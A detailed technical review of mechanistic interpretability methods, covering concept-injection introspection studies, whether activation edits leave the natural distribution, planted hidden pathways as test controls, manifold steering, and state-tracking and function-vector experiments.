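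Several groups have since repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts in two very large models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 4% to 32%. Neither gave a false alarm, but one had only 30 control trials and the other 50. Both models named the right concept much less often, in at most 14% of cases, and three quarters of the wrong concepts Qwen named were "apple".

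The wrong guesses suggest that the models react to an injection without identifying its content. Lederman and Mahowald found more evidence for this when they stopped adding the vector at the end of the prompt. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but for injections at later layers, it mentioned the right concept less often than before. Correct guesses also appeared later in the response than wrong ones. Naming the concept may therefore be ordinary steering, in which the vector makes the word more likely until it appears.

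A model may also report that nothing was injected even though the vector has affected the relevant computation. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs of detection in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the final layers weakened these signs before the model answered "no". When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

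*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how this could work in Gemma 3 27B. Some features in the layers soon after the edited one respond to many different injected vectors and suppress later features that normally make the model answer "no". Ablating the refusal direction raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Among OLMo checkpoints from each stage of training, only those saved after training on pairs of better and worse replies could tell injections from controls.

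Two results are evidence against the simpler explanation that the vectors push the model towards "yes". Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and saw no increase in affirmative answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested both adding and subtracting the difference between two concept vectors. If a single direction promoted "yes", adding and subtracting the difference could not both trigger a report, but both did so for 23% of the pairs of concepts that the model usually detected.

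But the models also said "yes" to questions that resemble the original one. At many layers in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, they were just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported an injection into itself more often than either of these. So a tendency to say "yes" to strange questions explains part of the detection rate, and at some layers perhaps all of it.

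Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the original design cannot show what the models detect. An injection edits the activations and also puts the model in an unusual state, so a report could depend on either. They added trials that left the activations unedited but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injections too. When the answer options included "manipulated prompt" as well as "manipulated activations", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no manipulation.

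Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They don't claim that the models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach a model to tell the two manipulations apart. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses a model trained to detect steering as a positive control, to check that its measurements would pick up that ability in a model that had it.

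### Testing for a conflict with the context

Lindsey suggests that a model may compare its activations with those that would be likely given the context. On this account, an injection of "bread" stands out because the rest of the conversation is unrelated to bread. Shifting or setting one component would create a mismatch with the context, since either edit leaves the rest of the context in place. Patching the residual stream at every position of a layer would not create this mismatch, because later layers would then receive only the state from the other prompt.

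The best evidence for a comparison of this kind comes from another of Lindsey's experiments. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Claude Opus 4.1 tended to call the word an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the word, the model tended to accept it as intended. The answer thus depended on whether the earlier activations matched the text.

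The evidence from the detection experiments is less clear. Lederman and Mahowald made the model say the concept word before they asked about injections. This should have made the injected state less surprising and detection rarer, but detection became slightly more common. However, a model that replies "Bread" to an explanation of an experiment has already said something odd, so the word did not give the concept a natural place in the conversation. Singh and colleagues' prompts about an obsession did not do so either. When a steered model corrects itself, the conflict that matters for the restart is between the question and the visible off-topic text, and an unsteered model also responds to that conflict.

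A better test would inject the same vector into two conversations, one about baking and one about tax returns, and ask about injections in both. Together with the existing controls, this test would distinguish between four explanations. The table shows where each explanation predicts more "yes" answers than in an ordinary conversation without an injection.

| What drives the report | Vector in a fitting conversation | Vector in an unrelated conversation | Odd prompt, no vector | Vector during a different question whose answer is "no" |
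|---|---|---|---|---|
| A push towards "yes" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conflict between state and context | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sensitivity to anything unusual | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Access to the edit itself | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The vectors should affect the output equally strongly in the two conversations. Otherwise, a lower detection rate in the one about baking could mean that the vector changed the output less there. Several of these influences may also operate at once, so the size of each difference matters, as well as whether it exists. Existing results on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B favour the third row, because odd prompts alone led the models to report an injection. The conversation that fits the vector would show whether conflict with the context adds to this effect.

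## Checking whether the model could have produced the edited activation

An edit can give a network an activation that no prompt would produce. Training shaped how the later layers respond to activations that arise from ordinary text (the natural distribution), but did little to determine how they respond to others. If an edit moves an activation outside the natural distribution and the output changes as predicted, the change may come from a part of the network that does nothing in normal runs.

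Whether the model could have produced the edited activation matters for any claim about how the unedited model works, because the mechanism the experiment seems to reveal may be active only because of the edit. It may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model.

### How an edit leaves the natural distribution

Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Grant, Han and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that replacing one coordinate can take an activation out of the disc. Take two natural activations, one at the right-hand edge and one at the top:

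- Source: c + (r, 0)
- Target: c + (0, r)

Copying the source's first coordinate into the target gives c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, or about 1.41r, so it lies outside the disc, although the network produces each of its coordinates in separate activations. If both activations lie on the edge at random angles, half of these swaps end up outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues extend the proof to any number of dimensions. Every swap stays inside a region only if the region contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. The only convex regions (those without dents or holes) with this property are boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes. Distributed alignment search rotates the coordinates before swapping them, but a rotated disc is still a disc, so some swaps still leave it.

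Both setting and shifting can move activations outside the disc. Setting the first coordinate to its value at the centre keeps every activation inside, but setting it to its value at the right-hand edge puts almost all of them outside. Adding a small amount to the first coordinate pushes out only the activations near that edge, and adding more than the disc's diameter pushes out all of them. Steering vectors carry this risk because they can be dozens of times longer than natural changes in activations.

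A whole activation patched in from another prompt is always a vector that the network can produce at that place, but its combination with the activations at other token positions may be unnatural. For example, an activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower could end up among activations computed from a sentence about the Colosseum.

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move activations in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

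- Adding a mean-difference vector, which is a shift.
- Replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, without changing any feature.
- Patching a subspace found by distributed alignment search, which is a setting intervention.

They measured the gap with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. With all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not make the methods invalid, because a departure from the natural distribution can be harmless.

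### Harmless and pernicious departures

A departure is harmless if later computation ignores it. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W, then adding any vector v with Wv = 0 changes nothing:

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

These vectors form the null-space of W. Grant and colleagues define a similar set for any function ψ, such as the whole downstream computation. The behavioural null-space of ψ over a set of activations X contains every v for which

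ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X

Suppose later layers use only the sign of one component, and this component is usually large when a second component is large. Patching a small positive value into the first component when the second is large creates a combination the model never produces. The sign is the same as before, so the output doesn't change.

Whether a change to an activation is harmless depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Adding a vector in the behavioural null-space of all later layers doesn't affect what those layers compute together, but it may still change what one of them computes, if a layer after that one cancels the difference. The added vector could then mislead a researcher who is studying that one layer.

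Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a neuron, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. Their example has an activation with four numbers, which feeds three units:

- Unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the three units and outputs "A" if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural activations. The mean for class A minus the mean for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the researcher adds this vector to both B activations.

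| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edited activations produce the answer "A", so a researcher who looked only at the answers would not see that they do so through different units. The activation in the last row works through unit 1, which also responds to a natural A. The one above it works only through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations.

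Grant and colleagues point out that the answer "A" disappears if you move the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. That mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a total of zero. But it is the exact average of the two natural A activations, so in this network even an average of natural activations can be unnatural. So losing an effect after such a projection is not conclusive.

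A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network has a third answer, "C", which depends on unit 3 and on a value supplied by the context. With natural activations, the network never answers "C" while that value is below 1, but after the edit it answers "C" once the value exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested the edit only at values below 0.75 would think it was safe. Grant and colleagues call these dormant behavioural changes and note that nobody can test every context.

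Their remedy changes how distributed alignment search is trained. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the values the patch is meant to produce. An additional loss then pulls the patched activation towards this average:

loss = ½ × squared distance − ½ × cosine similarity

In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, giving this loss a small weight brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. In a small synthetic network, a version of the loss that acts only on the causal subspaces reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Subspaces trained with this version also worked better on classes left out of training.

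The method needs natural examples with known values of every variable, and researchers have to trust the proposed variables to choose those examples. It also shrinks both harmless and pernicious departures, and a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to tell harmless departures from pernicious ones.

### The dispute over subspace patching

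Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace can produce the expected output through a hidden pathway, by combining two unrelated directions. One direction is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but later computation ignores it. The other is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but hardly varies on natural inputs.

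Their toy network takes a number x and computes

- h = (x, 0, x)
- y = 2h₂ + h₃

so the output always equals x. The signal travels through h₃, while h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant. Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in the component along (1, 1, 0) from a run on x = 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ would have given the same output, but this edit left h₃ at 1.

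Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave something to", where the right answer is the name that has appeared only once, "Mary". Earlier work had found that certain attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP layer after them contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search to look for a direction carrying this information in that MLP layer, as well as in the residual stream.

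The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the patch's intended effect.

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

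In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that the layer's own output weights ignore. Patching the whole activation, which includes the learned direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. (There, Makelov and colleagues counted as disconnected whatever the three attention heads that copy the name do not read.)

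MLP layers have many such directions. This one has 3,072 hidden neurons and only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because everything the earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it.

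Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, such directions reflect how a network distributes information, because natural activations often vary in ways that later layers ignore. They also object to the test because, they say, even h₃ in the toy network would fail it. In their calculation, removing the disconnected part of the h₃ direction leaves only 20% of the effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

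This calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1. Makelov and colleagues define patching along a subspace using a vector of length 1, which makes the output 5, the full effect. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 when what remains of it is rescaled, because the toy network has a single output and what remains of either direction points the same way. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between its directions artificial, since rotating the hidden coordinates would swap their roles.

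The objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a relative measure can show a large drop even when the probabilities barely change. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half. But the average logit difference in GPT-2 Small was about 3.5, so a drop of 46.7% is substantial. Makelov and colleagues argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same signal, and that three components with an effect this large would be enough to change the answer.

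Makelov and colleagues also reported misleading directions for facts, such as one that makes the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might only return the other prompt's answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

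The comparison with the whole MLP activation is the best evidence in this dispute. It shows that the layer's natural activations did not have the effect that the learned direction seemed to reveal, and it doesn't require splitting a direction into parts. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later co-authored the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

### Testing the tests with planted pathways

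In an ordinary network, we don't know which edits succeed for the wrong reason, so we can't tell how well a test detects them. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by building hidden pathways into GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway unit becomes active only if a later layer's input, measured along a chosen direction, exceeds its highest value on any benchmark prompt. The units are therefore inactive in unedited benchmark runs, and the model's answers stay the same.

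The models had to choose "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that", or "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including whole-activation patches, mean-difference vectors and distributed alignment search. After each intervention, they switched the pathways off. If a successful intervention then stopped producing the intended answer, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

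Some pathways were visible, meaning they pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges or switched on normally silent units. Others were in-range, meaning they acted through 128 neurons that each stayed within its natural range, so only the combination of their activations was unusual.

Liu and Chen scored each test by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the test tends to give genuine successes the higher warning scores. The table gives the range of averages across models and tasks.

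| Test | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the edited activation from natural ones | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Adding its unnatural part to other natural activations | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Limiting later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activity close to natural activity, then limiting it | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The first row covers two measures, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby ones. On the gender task, both did worse than chance for every model and every type of pathway, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. Edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway lets a small, typical-looking edit change the decision, while the model's own mechanism often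 needs a larger one.

The test in the second row comes from Grant and colleagues. It takes the part of the edited activation that nearby natural activations can't account for, adds it to other natural activations, and checks whether the output changes.

For their own test, Liu and Chen record the range of each MLP neuron downstream of the edit, using natural runs that give the same answer as the edited run. They then repeat the edited run with each neuron limited to its range and measure how much of the answer's lead over the alternative disappears. Unlike clamping a sparse-autoencoder feature, this lets a neuron vary within its range. A harmless departure in the null-space scores zero because later neurons don't respond to it.

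High scores on visible pathways are partly a result of the design. Naturally silent units have a natural range of zero, so the test switches them off, and Liu and Chen identified the wrong-mechanism successes in almost the same way. In-range pathways are a fairer challenge, and on these, limiting each neuron separately gave an AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving later activity towards natural combinations raised this to 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. It did not help enough on the gender task in Qwen (0.48) or GPT-2 (0.57).

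The experiments also showed that an optimised intervention can readily find a hidden pathway. When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on models with visible pathways, those pathways produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task. On the verb task, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen. High interchange intervention accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a subspace belongs to the model's own mechanism.

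In GPT-2, a training penalty on unnatural downstream activity reduced the share of successes that relied on visible pathways on the gender task from nearly 100% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. Even with the penalty, when Liu and Chen excluded the directions with the genuine signal, the search succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its remaining successes on the gender task still relied on visible pathways.

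### What the test found in unmodified models

Liu and Chen ran the range-limiting test on the same four models without planted pathways. They counted an intervention as suspicious if limiting the later neurons removed more than a typical natural lead. With standard methods, at most 0.8% of successful interventions were suspicious for any model and task, and none were suspicious for Qwen.

They also trained distributed alignment search with the main natural directions excluded. In Pythia-6.9B with one direction excluded, none of the search's 2,232 successes was suspicious. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded direction.

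In Qwen, by contrast, with one or four main directions excluded, about 30% of the successes on the verb task were suspicious (49 of 154 and 47 of 155, respectively), as were 12% to 14% on the gender task. The suspicious successes all came from edits at the last token and involved normally active neurons driven outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates, because limiting neurons to those ranges can also trigger self-repair in later layers and exaggerate the apparent dependence on out-of-range values.

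In a positive control using models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used visible (out-of-range) pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The low rates elsewhere are therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on neurons outside their natural ranges, but almost no evidence about unusual combinations of neurons that stay within range. The test also covered only MLP neurons at the last token position, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention.

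### Steering along the curve of natural activations

Researchers can restrict an edit to values that the model produces, instead of testing the edit afterwards. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each answer. The seven averages lay in order around a loop, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them.

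A straight line between two days leaves this loop. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would lie only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. Manifold steering follows the loop instead, passing Tuesday and Wednesday.

Wurgaft and colleagues edited the model at 50 points along each kind of path. Along the curve, probability moved smoothly from one day to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day. To measure this, they fitted another curve through the model's natural output probabilities and calculated how far the edited model's outputs strayed from it over the whole path.

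| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues call the straight path "linear steering" and treat it as the standard method of adding a vector. But in their formula, linear and manifold steering both replace the activation with a point on a path, so both are setting interventions. The experiment therefore tests two ways of choosing the value to set, and doesn't show how manifold steering compares with an ordinary shift, which keeps the rest of the prompt's activation.

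The curve's success is also unsurprising, because it passes through the average activations for the days in between. In a more demanding experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues started with a path through natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the activation curve's location. The resulting path for days matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24. The search was confined to 32 dimensions of the space in which they had fitted the curve, which may have made a match easier.

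Similar results held for a grid that the model learned from its prompt, and for a small video model that tracks a car. In the video model, following the straight path blurred the car or made its position ambiguous, while following the curved path moved it smoothly up a hill.

All these concepts have a known order, which Wurgaft and colleagues needed to fit the curve, and in the language tasks the answer is the concept itself. Refusal and sycophancy have no equally obvious order, and the researchers leave such concepts and longer answers to future work.

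### Changing the prompt instead of the activation

Another way to stay within the natural distribution is to change the prompt until the activation takes the desired value, rather than edit the activation directly. This approach is based on the philosophical distinction between interventional and backtracking counterfactuals, two ways of working out what would have happened if something had been different.

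An intervention leaves everything upstream of its target unchanged, as *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) formalises the alternative, which keeps the causal laws and changes the background conditions, so that the new value must arise from its usual causes.

Suppose a person of status 2 in the invented population from the beginning of this reference had an income of 50 instead of 40.

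| | Status | Income | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 2 | 40 | 64 |
| Intervention: income set to 50 | 2 | 50 | 65 |
| Backtracking: income becomes 50 | 3 | 50 | 70 |

In the last row, the person has a higher income because they have a higher status, which also improves their health directly.

In a network, the prompt is the only background condition for a forward pass, so backtracking means using a different prompt. The model then produces every activation itself, so the activations are all natural and fit together. But the new prompt also affects the output through routes other than the component being studied, just as status affects health directly. A researcher who changes the prompt therefore learns what normally accompanies a higher value of a component, but not how much that component contributes to the output.

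de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, describe two more difficulties. The desired value may be impossible under the existing laws, and unrelated background conditions may change along with the relevant ones. Their solution to the second is to choose in advance which conditions may vary and hold the others fixed. Pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as "king" and "queen", apply the same idea to a network.

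Researchers can change the prompt to see which activations the model produces on its own, then patch one of them into the original run to isolate its effect. If they cannot find a prompt that produces the desired value, the experiment may still show how to control the model, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model normally works.

### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first here, and a researcher who only wants to control the model can go straight to the last one.

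1. **Look for a natural example.** Find a prompt that produces roughly the intended value, and take the value from there. If the concept has a known order, check whether the natural activations lie on a curve before moving in a straight line.
2. **Measure the departure.** Compare the edited activations with natural ones, and use the distance between two separate sets of natural activations as a baseline. Report the result, but don't treat a small distance as proof that the mechanism is natural.
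3. **Patch the whole component.** If patching a learned direction works but patching the whole activation of the same layer or head does not, don't conclude that the component normally carries the information.
4. **Remove the disconnected part.** When the direction lies inside an MLP layer, take out the part that the output weights ignore, rescale the rest to length 1 and patch again. A large loss of effect is a warning.
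5. **Limit the later neurons.** Repeat the edited run with each neuron kept within its range for natural runs that give the same answer. If most of the effect disappears, the edit probably relies on unusual activity. If the effect survives, an unusual combination of neurons could still be responsible.
6. **Plant a pathway.** Add a hidden pathway to a copy of the model and confirm that the previous check detects it. Without this control, a negative result is hard to interpret.
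7. **Change the context.** Repeat the edit on new prompts, including ones about other subjects and ones where a different answer is almost as likely, since an effect that was dormant on the original prompts may appear there.

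## Testing whether later computation uses the edited value

An edit can pass all of these checks and still change only the answer. Suppose a model has a running total of 7 and is about to double it. A researcher edits the activation that holds the total, and the model answers 16 instead of 14. Either the total is now 8 and the model doubled it, or the edit only made "16" more likely. The researcher can tell which by repeating the edit with the next instruction changed from "double it" to "add one". If the model computes from the new total, it will answer 9, but an edit that only made "16" more likely would not produce a 9.

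### A task with a known next step

The state-tracking task that Shih and colleagues used, mentioned earlier, makes this test possible. The model reads a starting state and a list of moves, and writes down the state after each move. A state has two visible bits and one hidden bit. Each move flips one of the visible bits, so anyone can work those out by counting moves. The hidden bit depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to follow them step by step. (The model writes down the hidden bit too. It is hidden only from someone who just counts.)

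There were two versions of the task, Q8 and D8, named after the mathematical groups that supply their rules. With one choice of labels, two of the four moves in Q8 work like this:

- Move a flips the first visible bit. It also flips the hidden bit if the first visible bit was 1.
- Move b flips the second visible bit. It also flips the hidden bit if the two visible bits were different.

From visible bits 00 and hidden bit 0, move a followed by move b leads to visible bits 11 and hidden bit 1. The opposite order leads to the same visible bits, but with hidden bit 0.

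The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fine-tuned to write out every intermediate state. For comparison, Shih and colleagues used the original model and a copy fine-tuned on the same moves to write only the final state.

### Editing the hidden bit

The edit changes the residual stream at layer 12, at the token where the model has written the current hidden bit. It adds the mean activation for a target state minus the mean for the current state, with this difference projected onto a 16-dimensional subspace that Shih and colleagues call the register. The target state has the same visible bits as the current state but the opposite hidden bit. The means come from separate examples.

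Suppose the register had one dimension, with an average of −3 when the hidden bit is 0 and 3 when it is 1. In a run where the bit is 1 and the component is 3.4, the edit adds −6 and leaves −2.6, an ordinary value for a bit of 0. In a run where the bit is 0, it adds 6. The component in the first run was 0.4 above the average for a bit of 1 and is now 0.4 above the average for a bit of 0, so the edit sets the bit without setting the exact component.

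The edit doesn't change the written token, so the text still gives the original hidden bit, while the activation at that token's position now represents the opposite bit.

Say the current state in Q8 is 11 with hidden bit 1, and the edit changes the hidden bit to 0. The table shows what the next hidden bit should be.

| Next move | Computed from the original state | Computed from the edited state |
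|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |

The model can match the last column in both rows only if it applies the move to the edited bit. An edit that always pushed the model towards writing 0 would give the right answer for b but the wrong one for a.

The next hidden bit agreed with the edited state on 80% of 400 test items in Q8 and 91% of 400 in D8. Edits with the same number of dimensions in a random subspace, or in directions outside the register, produced agreement on about 2%. Replacing the token's whole activation with the mean for the target state worked no better than the register edit.

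In all three models, a linear classifier could read the hidden bit perfectly at the edited token, because the token contains the bit's value. But in the original model and the one trained only on final states, the edit did no better than chance.

### Separating a state from an answer

Shih and colleagues then kept the edited state and swapped the next move for one that leads to a different hidden bit. The model's answer changed with the move. Its answers agreed with the actual move more often than with the alternative, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.

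An activation taken from another run might also carry that run's next answer, which the model could copy. A test for this used a new value from a single run that was in the target state but whose next hidden bit was wrong for the current move. The model gave the right bit for the current move in 80% of cases in Q8 and 90% in D8, and the other run's next bit in the rest.

Without this control, a successful patch can be ambiguous. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies a model that reasons in a series of internal vectors instead of words. Patching in an intermediate state from another prompt changed the model's answer to that prompt's answer in up to 90.1% of cases. But the two prompts always had the same final input, so computing correctly from the patched state would also give the other prompt's answer. The model could therefore have either used the patched state in later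 computation or copied an answer carried over by the patch.

The results for Q8 and D8 also held in a second model family. In Mistral-7B, agreement with the edited state was 93% in Q8 and 94% in D8, and the gaps in the two control experiments ranged from 84 to 89 percentage points.

In all the tests above, Shih and colleagues supplied the correct states up to the edit. They also had the model write its own states, and kept only the runs that were correct up to that point (46% in Q8 and 77% in D8). Agreement at the next step was 66% in Q8, below the 70% pass mark they had set in advance, and 90% in D8. The final answer followed the edited state in 72% of cases in Q8 and 85% in D8. The final answers add less evidence than the next step, because once the model has written a state that fits the edit, later steps can follow from the text.

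### How the edited bit reaches the next state

To find the route, Shih and colleagues blocked 38 candidate connections and groups of components one at a time. They measured how much blocking each one reduced the model's preference for the edited state over the original.

In Q8, one attention connection at layer 22 accounted for 94% of the preference, and no other candidate accounted for more than 15%. This connection runs from the hidden-bit token to the position where the model predicts the next hidden bit. Restoring it brought back the whole effect, while blocking a matching connection from the visible bits changed almost nothing.

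In D8, the same connection accounted for only 24%. A set of four connections, which the researchers fixed before most of the tests, accounted for an average of 69% across ten samples of test items. Of random sets of four attention connections, 99.6% accounted for less.

One dimension out of the residual stream's 3,584 was enough to change the bit in Q8, and two were enough in D8. A variable can therefore occupy very few dimensions even when several routes carry its effect.

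Blocking these connections left the model's ordinary predictions largely intact. This suggests that the model can predict the next bit correctly in other ways when its activations aren't edited, so the connections explain how the edit takes effect better than they explain what the model normally depends on.

### Function vectors

Most steering experiments have no known update rule, so Shih and colleagues also studied function vectors, a common kind of steering vector that makes a model perform a task.

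Todd, Li and colleagues introduced the method in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave a model ten examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word. To find which attention heads carry information about the task, they shuffled the answers so the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its average from unshuffled prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that raised this probability most (ten heads for GPT-J).

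Adding the vector about a third of the way through GPT-J raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for prompts with no examples, and from 39% to 91% for prompts with shuffled examples. Adding the average of the whole activation instead gave 9.5% and 80%, respectively.

Shih and colleagues built a similar vector for the model they had trained on Q8. It produced the intended next state on 64% of test items, not far below the 80% for the register edit. But the change was 2.2 times as long as the register edit and pointed in a rather different direction (cosine similarity 0.25). At most 13% of its squared length lay in the register. The vector therefore did not write directly to the register, although later layers could still have turned the change into the same state.

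### Transplanting the natural activation

For ordinary tasks, Shih and colleagues tested a weaker prediction. If steering works by recreating the activation the model naturally has when it performs the task, then patching in that activation should also work, and so should a steering vector no larger than the natural change in activation.

They studied converting verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English to Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. They chose one layer and one strength for each model because steering worked well there, then tested 64 new prompts. Every edit changed the activation at the last token of a prompt with shuffled examples.

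Each edit's score is the average increase in the right answer's log-probability advantage over an alternative answer, divided by the increase from a reference patch. The reference patch replaced the last token's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer with those from the correct prompt. The model therefore computed its next token from the correct prompt's final activation, so the reference mainly shows how well the model does on the correct prompt. The patch made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 prompts, which was guaranteed if the model already does so on the correct prompts.

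| Edit at the chosen layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Same length: this prompt's natural change | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Same length: average natural change | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Same length: function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
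| Same length: random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural activation and the function vector at natural size each produced less than 2% of the reference gain. At full strength, the vector produced 54% of the gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but it was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In these two cases, steering did not work by recreating the model's own activation at that layer.

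Shih and colleagues edited layers 7 and 8, but the heads that supplied the function vectors are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama. Those heads have not yet written anything to the last token at the edited layers, so the natural activation there may contain little information about the task. That would explain both why patching it did nothing and why the natural change was so small. The result therefore does not show that a natural activation can never carry a task.

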